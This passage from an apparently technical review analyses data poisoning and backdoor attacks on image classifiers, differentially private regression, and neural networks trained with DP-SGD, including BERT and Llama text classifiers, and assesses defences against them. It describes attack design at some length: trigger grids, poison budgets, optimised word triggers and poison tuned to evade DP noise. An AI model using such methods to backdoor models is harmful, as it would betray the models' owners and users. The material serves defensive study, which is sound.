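Shejwalkar and colleagues varied three settings, one at a time. To save computation, they trained FixMatch for 50,000 steps instead of 200,000, and MixMatch and ReMixMatch for 100,000, so these results aren't directly comparable with those in the main table.

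The number of labels made little consistent difference. With 50 to 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate against FixMatch was almost always above 90%. The rate was lower against ReMixMatch, perhaps because ReMixMatch blends pairs of training images, which makes the grid fainter.

The choice of target class mattered more. FixMatch recognised only 72% of birds and 65% of cats in these shorter runs, and backdoors aimed at those classes did worse because fewer poisoned pictures received the right pseudo-label. The model recognised frogs and ships well, but attacks aimed at them succeeded only about 65% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the model doesn't rely on the grid. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, FixMatch recognised 97.5% of the target class without an attack, so the 88.1% comes from a favourable choice of class, and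 an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer may do worse.

The most surprising result is that the attack worked best with a moderate amount of poison. Of the six amounts tested, from 0.1% to 0.5% of the training data, those between 0.2% and 0.4% gave success rates above 60%. With too little poison, nearly all the poisoned pictures got the right pseudo-label, but there were too few to teach the model the trigger. With too much, some of them got arbitrary labels, and the model again learned to ignore the grid. It isn't clear why horses with the grid become harder to label when there are more of them, though the shortened training may be part of the reason. Even so, an attacker can't assume that doubling the poison will make up for a weak trigger.

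Three attempts to improve the attack helped little or not at all. Adding the Narcissus pattern to the grid failed because it spoiled the pseudo-labels. Using several copies of fewer pictures raised success against UDA from 81.5% to 84.3% and against FlexMatch from 87.9% to 89.1%, but the gain depended on the number of copies. Shejwalkar and colleagues also adapted Carlini's blends by taking ten pictures of the target class and making ten blends of each, from the clean picture to one with a strong trigger. The model labelled all the blends correctly, but the success rate stayed low, probably because many of them contained too little of the trigger for the model to learn from.

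### Influencing the pseudo-labels

Connor and Emanuele also study backdoors planted through unlabelled pictures alone, and they too conclude that success depends on the pseudo-labels. They design their attacks to influence which labels the model predicts for the poisoned pictures. The 2023 workshop version, *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Semi-Supervised Learning to Simple Backdoor Attacks*, reports an average success rate as high as 96.9%.

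Pseudo-labels help the attacker as long as most of the poisoned pictures receive the target class, because the model then trains itself to connect the trigger with that class. They hinder the attacker when they scatter over many classes. Poisoned pictures that are too easy to classify are probably less useful too, as the frogs and ships suggest, because a model that can easily recognise them from their natural features gains little by learning the trigger. An attacker would therefore want pictures that are hard to recognise but still receive the target class, and altering them too much risks losing that label.

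### Defences borrowed from labelled training

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five existing defences on four combinations of algorithm and dataset. Three try to repair the finished model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the clean labelled images. It lowered the attack's success against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 81.5%. Fine-pruning deletes the parts of the last convolutional layer that clean images don't activate before fine-tuning the model. It did no better, and on SVHN the backdoor still worked after 80% of these parts were removed.

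Neural attention distillation, the most effective of the three repairs, uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher and trains the original to match the teacher's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate against FixMatch to 64.0%, but accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.4%. On SVHN, the backdoor in FixMatch still worked 92.1% of the time, and accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. The repairs need clean labelled data, and the victim has very little.

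During training, anti-backdoor learning identifies examples whose loss falls unusually fast, since a trigger is easy to learn, and then trains the model to unlearn them. In semi-supervised learning, the strong distortions keep the loss on poisoned pictures about as high as on clean ones, so the method could not distinguish them, and the attack's success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%.

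The fifth defence, Strip, screens the model's inputs without changing the model. It distorts each input heavily and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes, since that suggests a trigger determines the answer. Strip caught over 90% of triggered images for FixMatch on SVHN, where the backdoor worked 97.1% of the time. It failed to detect the slightly less reliable backdoors in the other three combinations of algorithm and dataset, which worked between 80% and 90% of the time.

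### Filtering, obstructing and diluting the trigger

Wang and colleagues designed Backdoor Invalidator, a defence for semi-supervised learning that changes training in three ways. It blurs every image slightly, which removes most of a fine grid. In the first stage of training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to, instead of which one it does. It is harder to learn that a grid rules out nine other classes than that it means "horse". In the second stage, it blends unlabelled images with clean labelled ones, giving more weight to the clean ones. The trigger then appears with many different labels, which is what made DeHiB fail.

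They tested the defence on the grid and on Freq, a less visible trigger that alters an image's frequency components. With FixMatch and a budget of 0.2% of the dataset, the results were:

| Dataset | Success of the grid, before and after | Success of Freq, before and after | Accuracy under the grid attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% → 2.5% | 90.2% → 0.7% | 94.2% → 93.4% |
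| SVHN | 97.1% → 0.5% | 84.6% → 1.2% | 94.5% → 95.1% |
| STL-10 | 92.4% → 1.2% | 91.5% → 0.2% | 91.8% → 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.8% → 3.2% | 90.3% → 0.4% | 71.1% → 65.4% |

These results are far better than those of any borrowed defence. The abstract gives an average fall from 84.7% to 1.8% and says that the defence doesn't sacrifice accuracy. That isn't true on CIFAR-100, where FixMatch lost almost six points and FlexMatch slightly more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that accuracy sometimes suffers.

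The apparent accuracy gains on SVHN and STL-10 call for some caution, because Wang and colleagues took some of the "before" figures from Shejwalkar and colleagues. Under the grid attack on SVHN, FlexMatch's reported accuracy is 83.9% without the defence and 94.3% with it. Most of that gap probably comes from a difference in training, because FlexMatch reached 94.9% without any defence in the Freq experiment on the same dataset.

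The defence reduces accuracy more when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, the defended model was 93.4% accurate with 400 labels per class, 86.4% with 25, and 78.1% with four. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, FixMatch normally reaches about 90% with four labels per class, so the defence may lower accuracy by around 12 percentage points for the owners who most need semi-supervised learning.

Testing the parts of the defence separately shows which ones reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, blurring alone reduced the grid attack's success rate to 8.9% and kept accuracy at 92.6%. Teaching the model to rule classes out reduced the success rate to 1.2%, but accuracy fell to 86.4%. Blending alone did not harm accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 26.7% of the time. An owner with data like CIFAR-10 could get most of the benefit from blurring, but on CIFAR-100 blurring alone cut accuracy from 71.1%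 to 59.4%.

The defence also worked fairly well against larger budgets. When the attacker poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 (5% of the dataset), the grid succeeded 7.6% of the time. On CIFAR-100, poisoning every image of the target class raised the success rate to 21.3%.

In a pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a network trained from scratch with one pre-trained on clean ImageNet images. The pre-trained network was much less susceptible to the grid, especially during the first 100,000 training steps, presumably because it had already learned good natural features. Attack success rates measured on models trained from scratch may therefore overstate the risk to owners who start from a pre-trained network.

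The grid and Freq are both older than this defence, and a fine grid is close to the easiest pattern for a blur to remove. An attacker who expected the blur could make the grid's lines wider and further apart, so that averaging neighbouring pixels no longer removes them. The defence would then depend mainly on its other two parts, which stopped the fine grid on CIFAR-10, but the model might learn a coarse grid more easily.

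## Experiments on private logistic and ridge regression

The group privacy bound shows which budgets are certainly too small for an attack, but not which are large enough. To find out, Ma and colleagues built what they call the first poisoning attack aimed specifically at differentially private learners. They tested it on logistic regression and on ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights.

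Their attacker knows everything except the noise the learner will draw. In the experiments, the attacker alters existing records but does not add or delete any. In logistic regression, the attacker can change a record's features but not its class. In ridge regression, the attacker can change both the features and the numerical label. Private learners assume bounded data, so a poisoned record must stay within the same limits as a clean one, with a feature vector of norm at most 1 and a numerical label between −1 and 1.

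### Three goals and their costs

If the attacker wants a particular model, the cost is half the squared distance between the trained parameters θ and the target parameters θ′. If the attacker wants particular answers on a chosen set of inputs, the cost is the model's average loss on those inputs with the target answers as labels. If the attacker just wants errors on those inputs, the cost is minus the average loss on the true labels. J is again the average cost over the privacy noise.

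### Moving a record in the right direction

The attack first selects k records and then moves them in small steps. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector b and train the private learner on the current data.
2. Calculate how a slight move of each selected record would change the cost.
3. Move each record a little way in the direction that lowers the cost.
4. Pull back any record that has left the permitted range.

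The attack usually repeats this 5,000 times, drawing fresh noise each time. This is stochastic gradient descent on the data instead of the model, and it moves the records to values that help the attacker on average.

The second step looks expensive, because the effect of a move seems to require retraining the model once for every possible move. Convexity avoids this. For logistic regression with objective perturbation, the trained parameters satisfy

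λθ − Σ y_j x_j / (1 + exp(y_j θ·x_j)) + b = 0

where x_j and y_j are the features and class (+1 or −1) of record j, and λ is the weight of the penalty on large parameters. The left side is the slope of the loss, which is zero at the lowest point. If record i moves slightly, the slope at the old θ is no longer zero, and the lowest point shifts to where it is. The shift per unit of movement is −H^(-1) G, where G is the rate at which the left side changes as x_i moves and H is the rate at which it changes as θ moves. When the goal is a target model, multiplying this shift by θ − θ′ gives the change in cost.

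Ridge regression with one feature is simple enough to do by hand. If the parameter does not hit the learner's size limit, the condition gives

θ = (Σ x_j y_j − b) / (Σ x_j² + λ)

Suppose the denominator is 50 and record i has x_i = 0.5. Raising its label by 0.1 raises θ by 0.5 × 0.1 / 50, or 0.001. If θ is 0.4 and the attacker wants it to be 1, the attack raises the label to its limit of 1. A single record has little effect here, so the attacker needs many.

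### Attacking the learner without its noise

A simpler version of the attack sets b to zero and targets the ordinary, non-private learner instead. Ma and colleagues still test the resulting poisoned data on the private learner.

For output perturbation with a target model, this substitute loses nothing. The learner adds noise with an average of zero after training, so

J = ½‖θ₀ − θ′‖² + ½E‖b‖²

where θ₀ is the model before the noise and E‖b‖² is the average squared length of the noise. The attacker can influence only the first term. The second is a floor that remains even if θ₀ hits the target exactly. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) finds a similar effect on the accuracy of unpoisoned models, where output perturbation shifts the whole error curve up by a roughly constant amount.

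In objective perturbation, the data also determine how far a given noise vector b moves the model, so an attacker who accounts for the noise can do better than one who ignores it.

### Which records to choose

Trying every set of k records is impractical, so Ma and colleagues use two shortcuts. "Shallow" selection takes the k records for which a small initial change would most affect the attacker's objective. "Deep" selection first lets the attacker change every record, with a mild penalty for distance, and then keeps the k records that moved furthest. Each method can target the learner with or without noise, which gives four versions of the attack. Deep selection with the noisy learner generally worked best.

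### Ten records or all 317

The first test used 21 points on a line, with the positive class on the right and the negative class on the left. To cause errors, an attacker who could move every point swapped the two groups, and the learner's single parameter changed sign.

The main artificial dataset has 317 points in a disc, which a diagonal line separates into two classes. The attacker wants either to make the model's dividing line vertical or to make the model do badly on points labelled by a vertical line. The victim is logistic regression with objective perturbation, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 10.

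| Goal | Cost with 10 records moved | Cost with all 317 moved |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on chosen inputs | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Target labels | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Target model | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ten records are too few to reduce the cost significantly. They show the clean costs only in plots, but the first two goals use the same test points and labels, so both attacks start from the same average loss. One attack raised it to 0.60 and the other lowered it to 0.49. If both moved it in the intended direction, the clean loss was between these values, and moving ten records changed it by at most 0.11. The theorem allows it to rise or fall by a factor of up to e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7.

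The clean cost for the target model was probably about 4.1. Ma and colleagues also trained the private learner on data for which the noise-free model is exactly the target, (2.6, 0), and the cost was still 2.12. That remaining cost comes entirely from the privacy noise and corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.1, compared with a target length of only 2.6. On the clean data, the noise-free model is (1.86, 1.85), and its distance from the target adds roughly 2.0 to the cost.

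The strongest attack on this goal reached a cost of 1.08 according to one passage of the paper and 1.20 according to another. Its noise-free model, (2.21, 0.04), misses the target slightly, yet the cost is only about half of the 2.12 that perfectly suited data gave. The miss accounts for less than 0.1 of the cost, so nearly all of it must come from noise. The attack seems to have arranged the records so that the same noise moves the model less, presumably by pushing them outwards, which makes the loss rise more steeply around its minimum.

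### Patients and wine

The first real dataset describes the spines of 310 orthopaedic patients with six features each, and the model predicts whether a patient's vertebrae are abnormal. Ma and colleagues picked one abnormal patient and that patient's ten nearest neighbours within the abnormal class, and the attacker tried to make the model classify these ten as normal. ε was again 0.1. The attacker changed between 20 and 100 records, up to almost a third of the dataset.

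They count the attack as successful if J falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives each class a probability of 50%. The attack achieved this against both objective and output perturbation. J must be below ln 2 if the model misclassifies all ten patients in every training run, but it can also be below ln 2 when some runs fail, so the attack's success rate could be well below 100%. For example, an attack that gives a loss of 0.3 in 60% of runs and 1.2 in the other 40% has an average loss of 0.66, even though it fails in that 40%. A J below ln 2 does guarantee that the model's score, averaged over patients and runs, leans towards "normal".

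The second real dataset has 1,598 red wines with eleven chemical features and a quality score. The victim is private ridge regression with ε = 1, and the attacker wants it to give a top score to one of the worst wines. Changing 100 records, or 6.3% of the dataset, substantially reduced the attacker's cost for both private methods. For 100 changes, the theorem guarantees only that the cost falls by at most a factor of e^100, which is no meaningful protection. The remaining resistance must come from something else, such as the 1,498 unchanged records.

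### Why the attack falls so far short of the bound

With 100 changed records and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows the cost to fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. On the artificial data, even moving all 317 records reduced the target-label cost by less than a factor of two and the target-model cost by less than four. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may be too loose for these learners or the attack too weak.

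When the goal is a target model, a large part of the gap arises because the theorem is loose. In the standard version of objective perturbation, which Oprea and Jagielski (2021) reproduce in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, the noise vector's average length is at least 2d/ε for d features. With two features and ε = 0.1, this is 40, and the average squared length is at least 2,400. Each record adds at most ¼ to the curvature of the logistic loss, so with 317 records and λ = 10 the curvature never exceeds 10 + 317/4, or about 89. The noise therefore adds at least ½ × 2,400/89², or 0.15, to the cost, wherever the attacker puts the records.

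The general theorem gives a lower bound of about 0.0002 for an attacker with 100 records. This short calculation, which uses a few facts about the learner, gives a lower bound of 0.15 even for an attacker who moves all 317. The attack reached about 1.1 with all the records. A better attack might get closer to 0.15, or a more careful calculation might raise that bound.

The same floor helps interpret the last experiment, in which Ma and colleagues fixed k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5. The cost fell towards the theoretical limit, and they conclude that weaker privacy makes attacks easier. This is probably right, but for a target model part of the fall would happen without any attack. Raising ε fivefold shrinks the noise vector to about a fifth of its length, which reduces its contribution to the cost to about a twenty-fifth. The theoretical limit is also practically zero throughout,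 so any falling cost approaches it. In relative terms the gap grows, because the permitted reduction rises from a factor of e^10 to a factor of e^50.

### Was the clean model any good?

A defence against poisoning is not worth having if it makes the model useless. In this learner, each record contributes a gradient of length less than 1, while the noise acts like an extra gradient with an average length of at least 40. This noise makes it hard for ten poisoned records to influence the model, but also for ten honest ones. The problem looks worse for the patient data. With six features, the noise has an average length of at least 120, whereas the gradients of all 310 patients at the starting point θ = 0 add up to a length of at most 155, which they reach only if they all point the same way.

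Ma and colleagues do not report how accurate their private models were without poison. Wang (2018), in *Revisiting differentially private linear regression*, gives a rough idea of what to expect. He tested private linear regression on 36 real datasets, including one called "wine", although his version of privacy has a small δ and he scaled the data differently. Objective perturbation had these errors on the wine data:

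| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Trivial prediction | 0.0566 |
| Ordinary regression, no privacy | 0.0202 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 1 | 0.0327 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.1 | 0.153 |

At ε = 1, the private model keeps about two thirds of the improvement over the trivial prediction. At ε = 0.1, its error is almost three times that of the trivial prediction. Across all 36 datasets, objective perturbation had a larger error than the trivial prediction on 26 at ε = 0.1 and 8 at ε = 1. Better private methods existed, but at ε = 0.1 none of the five tested beat the trivial prediction on the wine dataset.

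The wine experiment is thus the more realistic of the two real-data tests, and its attacker changed enough records to make the privacy guarantee irrelevant. The experiments at ε = 0.1 are probably less informative about useful private models, since much of the apparent resistance to poisoning may come from noise that would spoil the model anyway.

### Comparing private models with ordinary ones

Ma and colleagues compare a poisoned private model with an unpoisoned one. An owner deciding whether to adopt differential privacy as a defence needs to know how a private model compares with a non-private one under the same attack. Oprea and Jagielski made this comparison with objective-perturbed logistic regression. They used Ma and colleagues' artificial data, with every point moved to the edge of the disc, and MNIST images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5.

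Their attack is much cruder. It replaces five training records with five copies of the target, all with the wrong label. They score a defence by

V = (L_private,poisoned − L_ordinary,clean) / (L_ordinary,poisoned − L_ordinary,clean)

where each L is a loss on the target. A perfect defence scores 0, and a defence that changes nothing scores 1.

| Data | ε | Accuracy of the private model | Median V |
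|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 |
| Artificial | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 |
| Artificial | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 |

By this measure, the private models did worse than ordinary ones in every row, and they did even worse with stronger privacy. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that differential privacy alone does not defend against poisoning.

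That conclusion holds for an owner who wants a low loss on the target, but V mixes the damage from poison with the damage from noise. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 0.01 on the target, which poisoning raises to 0.03, and a private model has a loss of 0.20 with or without poison. The attack has no effect on the private model, yet V is 9.5. This may partly explain the high scores on MNIST, because five records barely affect an ordinary model trained on so many images, which makes the denominator small. The results therefore do not establish that poison moves a private model more than an ordinary one, and Oprea and Jagielski say that they do not contradict Ma and colleagues.

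Another result is harder to explain away. The points that a single poisoned record affected most in ordinary training were also the ones that private training misclassified most often, even without poison. The correlation between poisoning damage and private accuracy was −0.96 on the artificial data and −0.83 on MNIST. (The main text says these experiments used 100 targets, while the appendix says 20.) This pattern fits the group privacy bound, which gives the least protection to inputs that the private model already tends to get wrong. For a borderline input, an owner who trains privately may be replacing a risk of poisoning with a near certainty of frequent errors.

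### Later attacks on convex models

No stronger attack designed for output or objective perturbation seems to have appeared since 2019. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) developed new poisoning attacks on private training in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, but used them to measure how much privacy DP-SGD actually gives.

The most relevant advance concerns ordinary convex models. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) add poisoned records one at a time to steer a learner towards a chosen model. They prove that the attack approaches any attainable target. The distance to the target shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of poisoned records, so halving it takes about four times as many records. Ma and colleagues' attack has no such guarantee, so it could stop at a poor set of poisoned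 records.

An attack of this kind should carry over directly to output perturbation, where it would bring θ₀ close to the target and leave only the noise floor. Testing it against a private learner would help show how much of the gap comes from a weak attack.

Private linear regression trained by gradient descent has a more specific weakness, which an attacker can exploit by choosing records with very small features and giving them labels far from their true values. *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can set some labels to any value. A record's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by its prediction error, and standard clipping limits only the length of this product. If the limit is 1, a record with features of length 0.01 can have an error of 100 without being clipped. This attack would not work in the wine experiment,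 where labels have to stay between −1 and 1.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to clip the features and the error separately. They prove that the algorithm is private and accurate when an attacker corrupts a small share of the labels, given enough data from a suitable distribution. Unlike with group privacy, the number of corrupted labels it can tolerate grows with the dataset, because the protection comes from clipping the error and not from ε. It does not protect against an attacker who also changes the features, and Liu and colleagues knew of no efficient private algorithm that did.

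## Experiments on neural networks trained with DP-SGD

DP-SGD stops some poisoning attacks on neural networks, including some with far more poisoned records than the privacy guarantee covers, but it fails against thousands of poisoned records. Clipping provides most of the protection against a single poisoned record. Results for larger groups are mixed, and the noise that helped against them has sometimes ruined the model.

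### How clipping and noise act on a poisoned gradient

A poisoned example usually conflicts with what the model learns from clean data, so its loss and gradient tend to be large. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured this in small models trained to classify pictures of clothing. Poisoned gradients were larger on average than clean ones and pointed in a different direction. The gap was wider when training continued from an already trained model, because that model fit the clean data and so produced small gradients on it. In backdoor attacks, the gap shrank as the model learned the trigger.

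Clipping limits the length of each example's gradient but not the sum of several gradients that point the same way. Suppose, for example, that a batch has 100 examples and the clipping limit C is 1. One poisoned example has a gradient of length 10 in the attacker's direction, and each of the 99 clean examples pushes the other way by 0.05. Without clipping, the poisoned gradient outweighs the clean ones by 10 to 4.95. Clipping shortens the poisoned gradient to 1 and leaves the clean ones unchanged, so the clean ones outweigh it by 4.95 to 1. But if five of the 100 examples are poisoned, their clipped gradients add up to 5, which is more than the clean total of 4.75.

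The noise does not depend on how many records the attacker has poisoned. With σ = 1 and C = 1, it has a standard deviation of 1 in the attacker's direction, enough to hide one clipped gradient at a single step. Over many steps the noise partly cancels out, while the poisoned gradients add up. Suppose training takes 5,000 steps and uses each record 50 times. One poisoned record can then push the model by at most 50, while the noise shifts it randomly by about √5,000, or 71. Twenty poisoned records can push it by up to 1,000, and the random shift is still about 71. This calculation is simplified, because gradients change direction as the model changes, but it shows how a group of poisoned records can overcome noise that hides one of them.

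### One poisoned record, then several

Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD against a targeted clean-label attack called Poison Frogs. The attacker slightly alters a record of one class so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the target. The attacker knows the model's exact parameters. The victim continues training the model on the original data plus the poison.

The researchers tried up to 100 different poisoned records against each target, one at a time. They counted the attack as successful if any record made the model misclassify the target at any point during 50 epochs. This measure favours the attacker, who in practice would probably get only one try.

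Without a defence, the attack succeeded against 47% of targets on Purchase-100, a dataset of customers' shopping records, and 50% on CIFAR-10. For the settings that Hong and colleagues highlight, the table gives the attack's success rate and the accuracy lost as a share of the original accuracy.

| Data and model | Clipping alone | Accuracy lost | Clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
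| Purchase-100, linear classifier | 9.3% | under 10% | 9.0% | under 10% |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 1.3% | 4% | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 21.0% | 48% | 21.2% | 15% |

Noise adds almost no protection in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, however, the model lost much less accuracy with noise than without it at the same clipping limit. This may reflect variation between training runs, since noise wouldn't normally improve accuracy that much.

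Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could use several records at once. On Purchase-100, these attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit tested. Tightening the limit from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisoned records needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding noise stopped most attacks. With σ = 0.4, success against the linear classifier fell to 7%, and the successful attacks needed 27.5 records on average. With σ = 1, no attack on a small network succeeded. But the linear classifier lost 75% of its accuracy and the network lost 61%, leaving both nearly unusable.

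Another experiment on Purchase-100 gives a clue about where the protection comes from. Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD either for the original training on clean data or for the later training on poisoned data. (They actually used a private version of Adam, a close relative of SGD.)

| Original training | Training on poisoned data | Success with one record | Success with several | Records needed |
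|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.6% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | Private | 17.8% | 61.6% | 2.5 |
| Private | Ordinary | 16.7% | 100% | 3.5 |

In the last row, the poisoned data never passes through private training, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it. Yet a single poisoned record succeeds as rarely as in the row above, so this part of the protection does not come from a limit on the influence of poisoned records. Hong and colleagues suggest that privately trained models make more confident decisions near the boundary between classes, which would force the attacker to change the parameters more.

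Hong and colleagues also tested two attacks that aim to lower a linear classifier's overall accuracy, with one poisoned record for every 2.5 clean ones. Randomly flipped labels lowered accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with it. The stronger attack added 4,320 records, of which 3,970 were copies of the same picture of a coat. It lowered accuracy by 17.8% without a defence and 21.7% with a clipping limit of 2. Identical pictures all push the model in the same direction, which is when clipping should help least. Hong and colleagues call such poison unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would find it.

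Hong and colleagues did not calculate ε for their attacks. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee. In one setting σ was 0.01, so a clipped gradient could be up to 100 times as long as the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. These experiments show that the operations inside DP-SGD can stop an attack, but they do not show that a meaningful privacy guarantee does.

### Clipping or noise?

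Later papers cite Hong and colleagues for opposite conclusions. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, write that Hong and colleagues found noise to be the main factor. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, describe an earlier analysis, evidently the same one, as crediting clipping alone. Each description leaves out half of the results, which were that clipping was enough against one poisoned record, but only noise greatly reduced the success of attacks that used several.

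Oprea and Jagielski also attribute DP-SGD's protection to clipping. After finding that objective perturbation was a poor defence, they trained logistic regression on the digits 3 and 5 with clipped gradients and no noise. The attacker again inserted five mislabelled copies of the target. Their score V is 0 for a perfect defence and 1 for no defence.

| Clipping limit | Accuracy | Median V | Share of targets with V below 1 |
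|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | under 25% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |

Without clipping, accuracy was 95.7%. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that clipping offers some robustness and probably explains the earlier successes of DP-SGD. The evidence is weak. They used 20 targets, which means clipping beat ordinary training on 9, 12 and 10 of them at the three looser limits, about as often as expected by chance. Clipping outperformed objective perturbation, but the two methods differ in more than whether they add noise. The experiment also used a linear model, and Oprea and Jagielski never tested full DP-SGD. Their appendix mentions a study of federated learning by Sun and colleagues in which adding noise gave more protection than clipping alone.

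Their broader argument still helps interpret the other experiments. A private algorithm may resist poisoning no better than a non-private one, and if it does resist better, the reason may be unrelated to its value of ε.

### Image attacks with 500 or 2,500 poisoned pictures

Geiping and colleagues compared their own defence with others, including DP-SGD. Their defence creates poisoned examples during training and teaches the model to classify correctly despite them. The attacked model was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

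In one test, the attacker altered 500 training images (1%), changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, so that the network represented them much like a chosen target. The victim retrained only the last layer. Without a defence, all 20 attacks succeeded. DP-SGD with noise levels of 0.0001 and 0.001 stopped none of them. At 0.01, the attack success rate fell to 85%, but accuracy also fell, from 92% to 70%. Two automatic filters stopped every attack and reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, but they were given the number of poisoned images, which is unrealistic.

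The second test was a backdoor attack that placed a small patch on 2,500 of the 50,000 photographs (5%). DP-SGD reduced the success rate of a noisy checkerboard patch from 70% to 50%, but the success rate of a Firefox logo patch rose from 80% to 94%. Accuracy was about 69% in both cases. With 20 trials each, the size of these changes is uncertain, but DP-SGD did not appear to help against the logo. One possible reason is that the noise it adds interferes more with the varied natural features of the photographs than with a logo that is identical in every patched image.

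These experiments may not have used standard DP-SGD. *Witches' Brew* (2020), an earlier paper by Geiping and others, clips the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, so a single poisoned image can still dominate the batch. In the 2021 backdoor test, DP-SGD added only about a minute to a 17-minute training run. Calculating a separate gradient for every image normally slows training much more, which suggests that Geiping and colleagues may have clipped whole batches here too. If so, they mainly tested the effect of noise, because clipping would have given little protection. They also report noise levels instead of ε, so the results can't be matched to a privacy guarantee.

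*Witches' Brew* also describes how an attacker who knows the noise level can get around the defence by applying the same clipping and noise while designing the poison. The poison then works better against a victim who trains with DP-SGD. Most tests of DP-SGD use attacks designed for ordinary training, so they may make the defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker who prepared for it.

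### Text classifiers

The results on text look much more favourable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, planted backdoors in three kinds of text classifier, the largest being BERT, a pre-trained language model with 109 million parameters. They put the phrase "differential privacy" in front of some training texts and gave those texts the wrong label. They poisoned 100 IMDb film reviews (0.4% of the training set), 500 DBPedia encyclopedia entries (0.09%) and 25 TREC questions (about 0.5%).

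Attack success here is the share of triggered texts that the model puts in the attacker's class, minus the share it would put there without the trigger. The table shows accuracy and then attack success for BERT.

| Dataset | No defence | Clipping alone, C = 0.00001 | Noise alone, σ = 0.01 | Clipping and noise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.2%, 90.7% | 84.8%, −0.9% | 86.4%, 4.3% | 86.8%, 33.9% |
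| DBPedia | 95.6%, 75.0% | 99.2%, −0.2% | 99.1%, 0.0% | 99.2%, 44.5% |
| TREC | 95.8%, 100% | 95.4%, 100% | 96.2%, 100% | 87.4%, 30.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that clipping and noise work better together. This is true when each is as strong alone as in the combination, but on IMDb and DBPedia the last column uses milder settings than the two before it. On these datasets, an owner could get better protection at a similar accuracy from noise alone. The combination has a clear advantage only on TREC, where it lowers accuracy by eight points. Xu and colleagues suggest that TREC is harder to defend because its questions average only 11 words, so the trigger makes up a larger part of each text.

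The backdoor's success depends heavily on the strength of the noise. On IMDb, doubling σ from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the success rate of the backdoor in BERT from 90.8% to 4.3%. A model owner who doesn't know about an attack can't measure its success, so finding the right setting would be partly guesswork.

Clipping alone stopped 100 and even 500 poisoned records in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't reliably stop a handful in Hong and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues used clipping limits as low as 0.0000001, while Hong and colleagues report no further benefit below 0.1. At a limit as low as 0.0000001, nearly every gradient is longer than the limit, so each example has about the same influence, however surprising it is. The attackers' goals also differ. Hong and colleagues' attacker needed only one misclassification at any time during training, whereas a backdoor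 has to work on many texts in the finished model.

Slower learning may also help heavily clipped models resist backdoors. In one comparison, these models trained for an average of 28.7 epochs, against 8.9 for ordinary ones, and training stopped when a model no longer improved. If a heavily clipped model learns the ordinary task first, training could stop before it learns the trigger. Xu and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed early stopping as a separate defence.

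An optimised trigger can succeed despite the same clipping. Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the model and uses its gradients to find three words that push it towards the wrong class. On DBPedia, with a convolutional network and C = 0.00001, the fixed phrase succeeded 0.2% of the time and the optimised trigger 98.6%. Both attacks used 500 records and left accuracy at about 98.5%. The optimised words already influence the model, so the poison presumably needs to change it less, and small gradients are enough.

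Xu and colleagues don't report ε either. Two of the three combined settings use σ = 0.005, at which a clipped gradient can be 200 times as long as the noise's standard deviation in any one direction, so training in those settings guarantees almost no privacy.

### A large language model at ε = 1 and ε = 8

Waheed and colleagues tested a much larger model than the other studies of neural networks did and, unlike them, stated the value of ε. Their paper, revised in September 2026, is also more recent. Their software library, Amulet, measures how a defence against one risk affects other risks. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to judge whether film reviews in the SST-2 dataset are positive or negative. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

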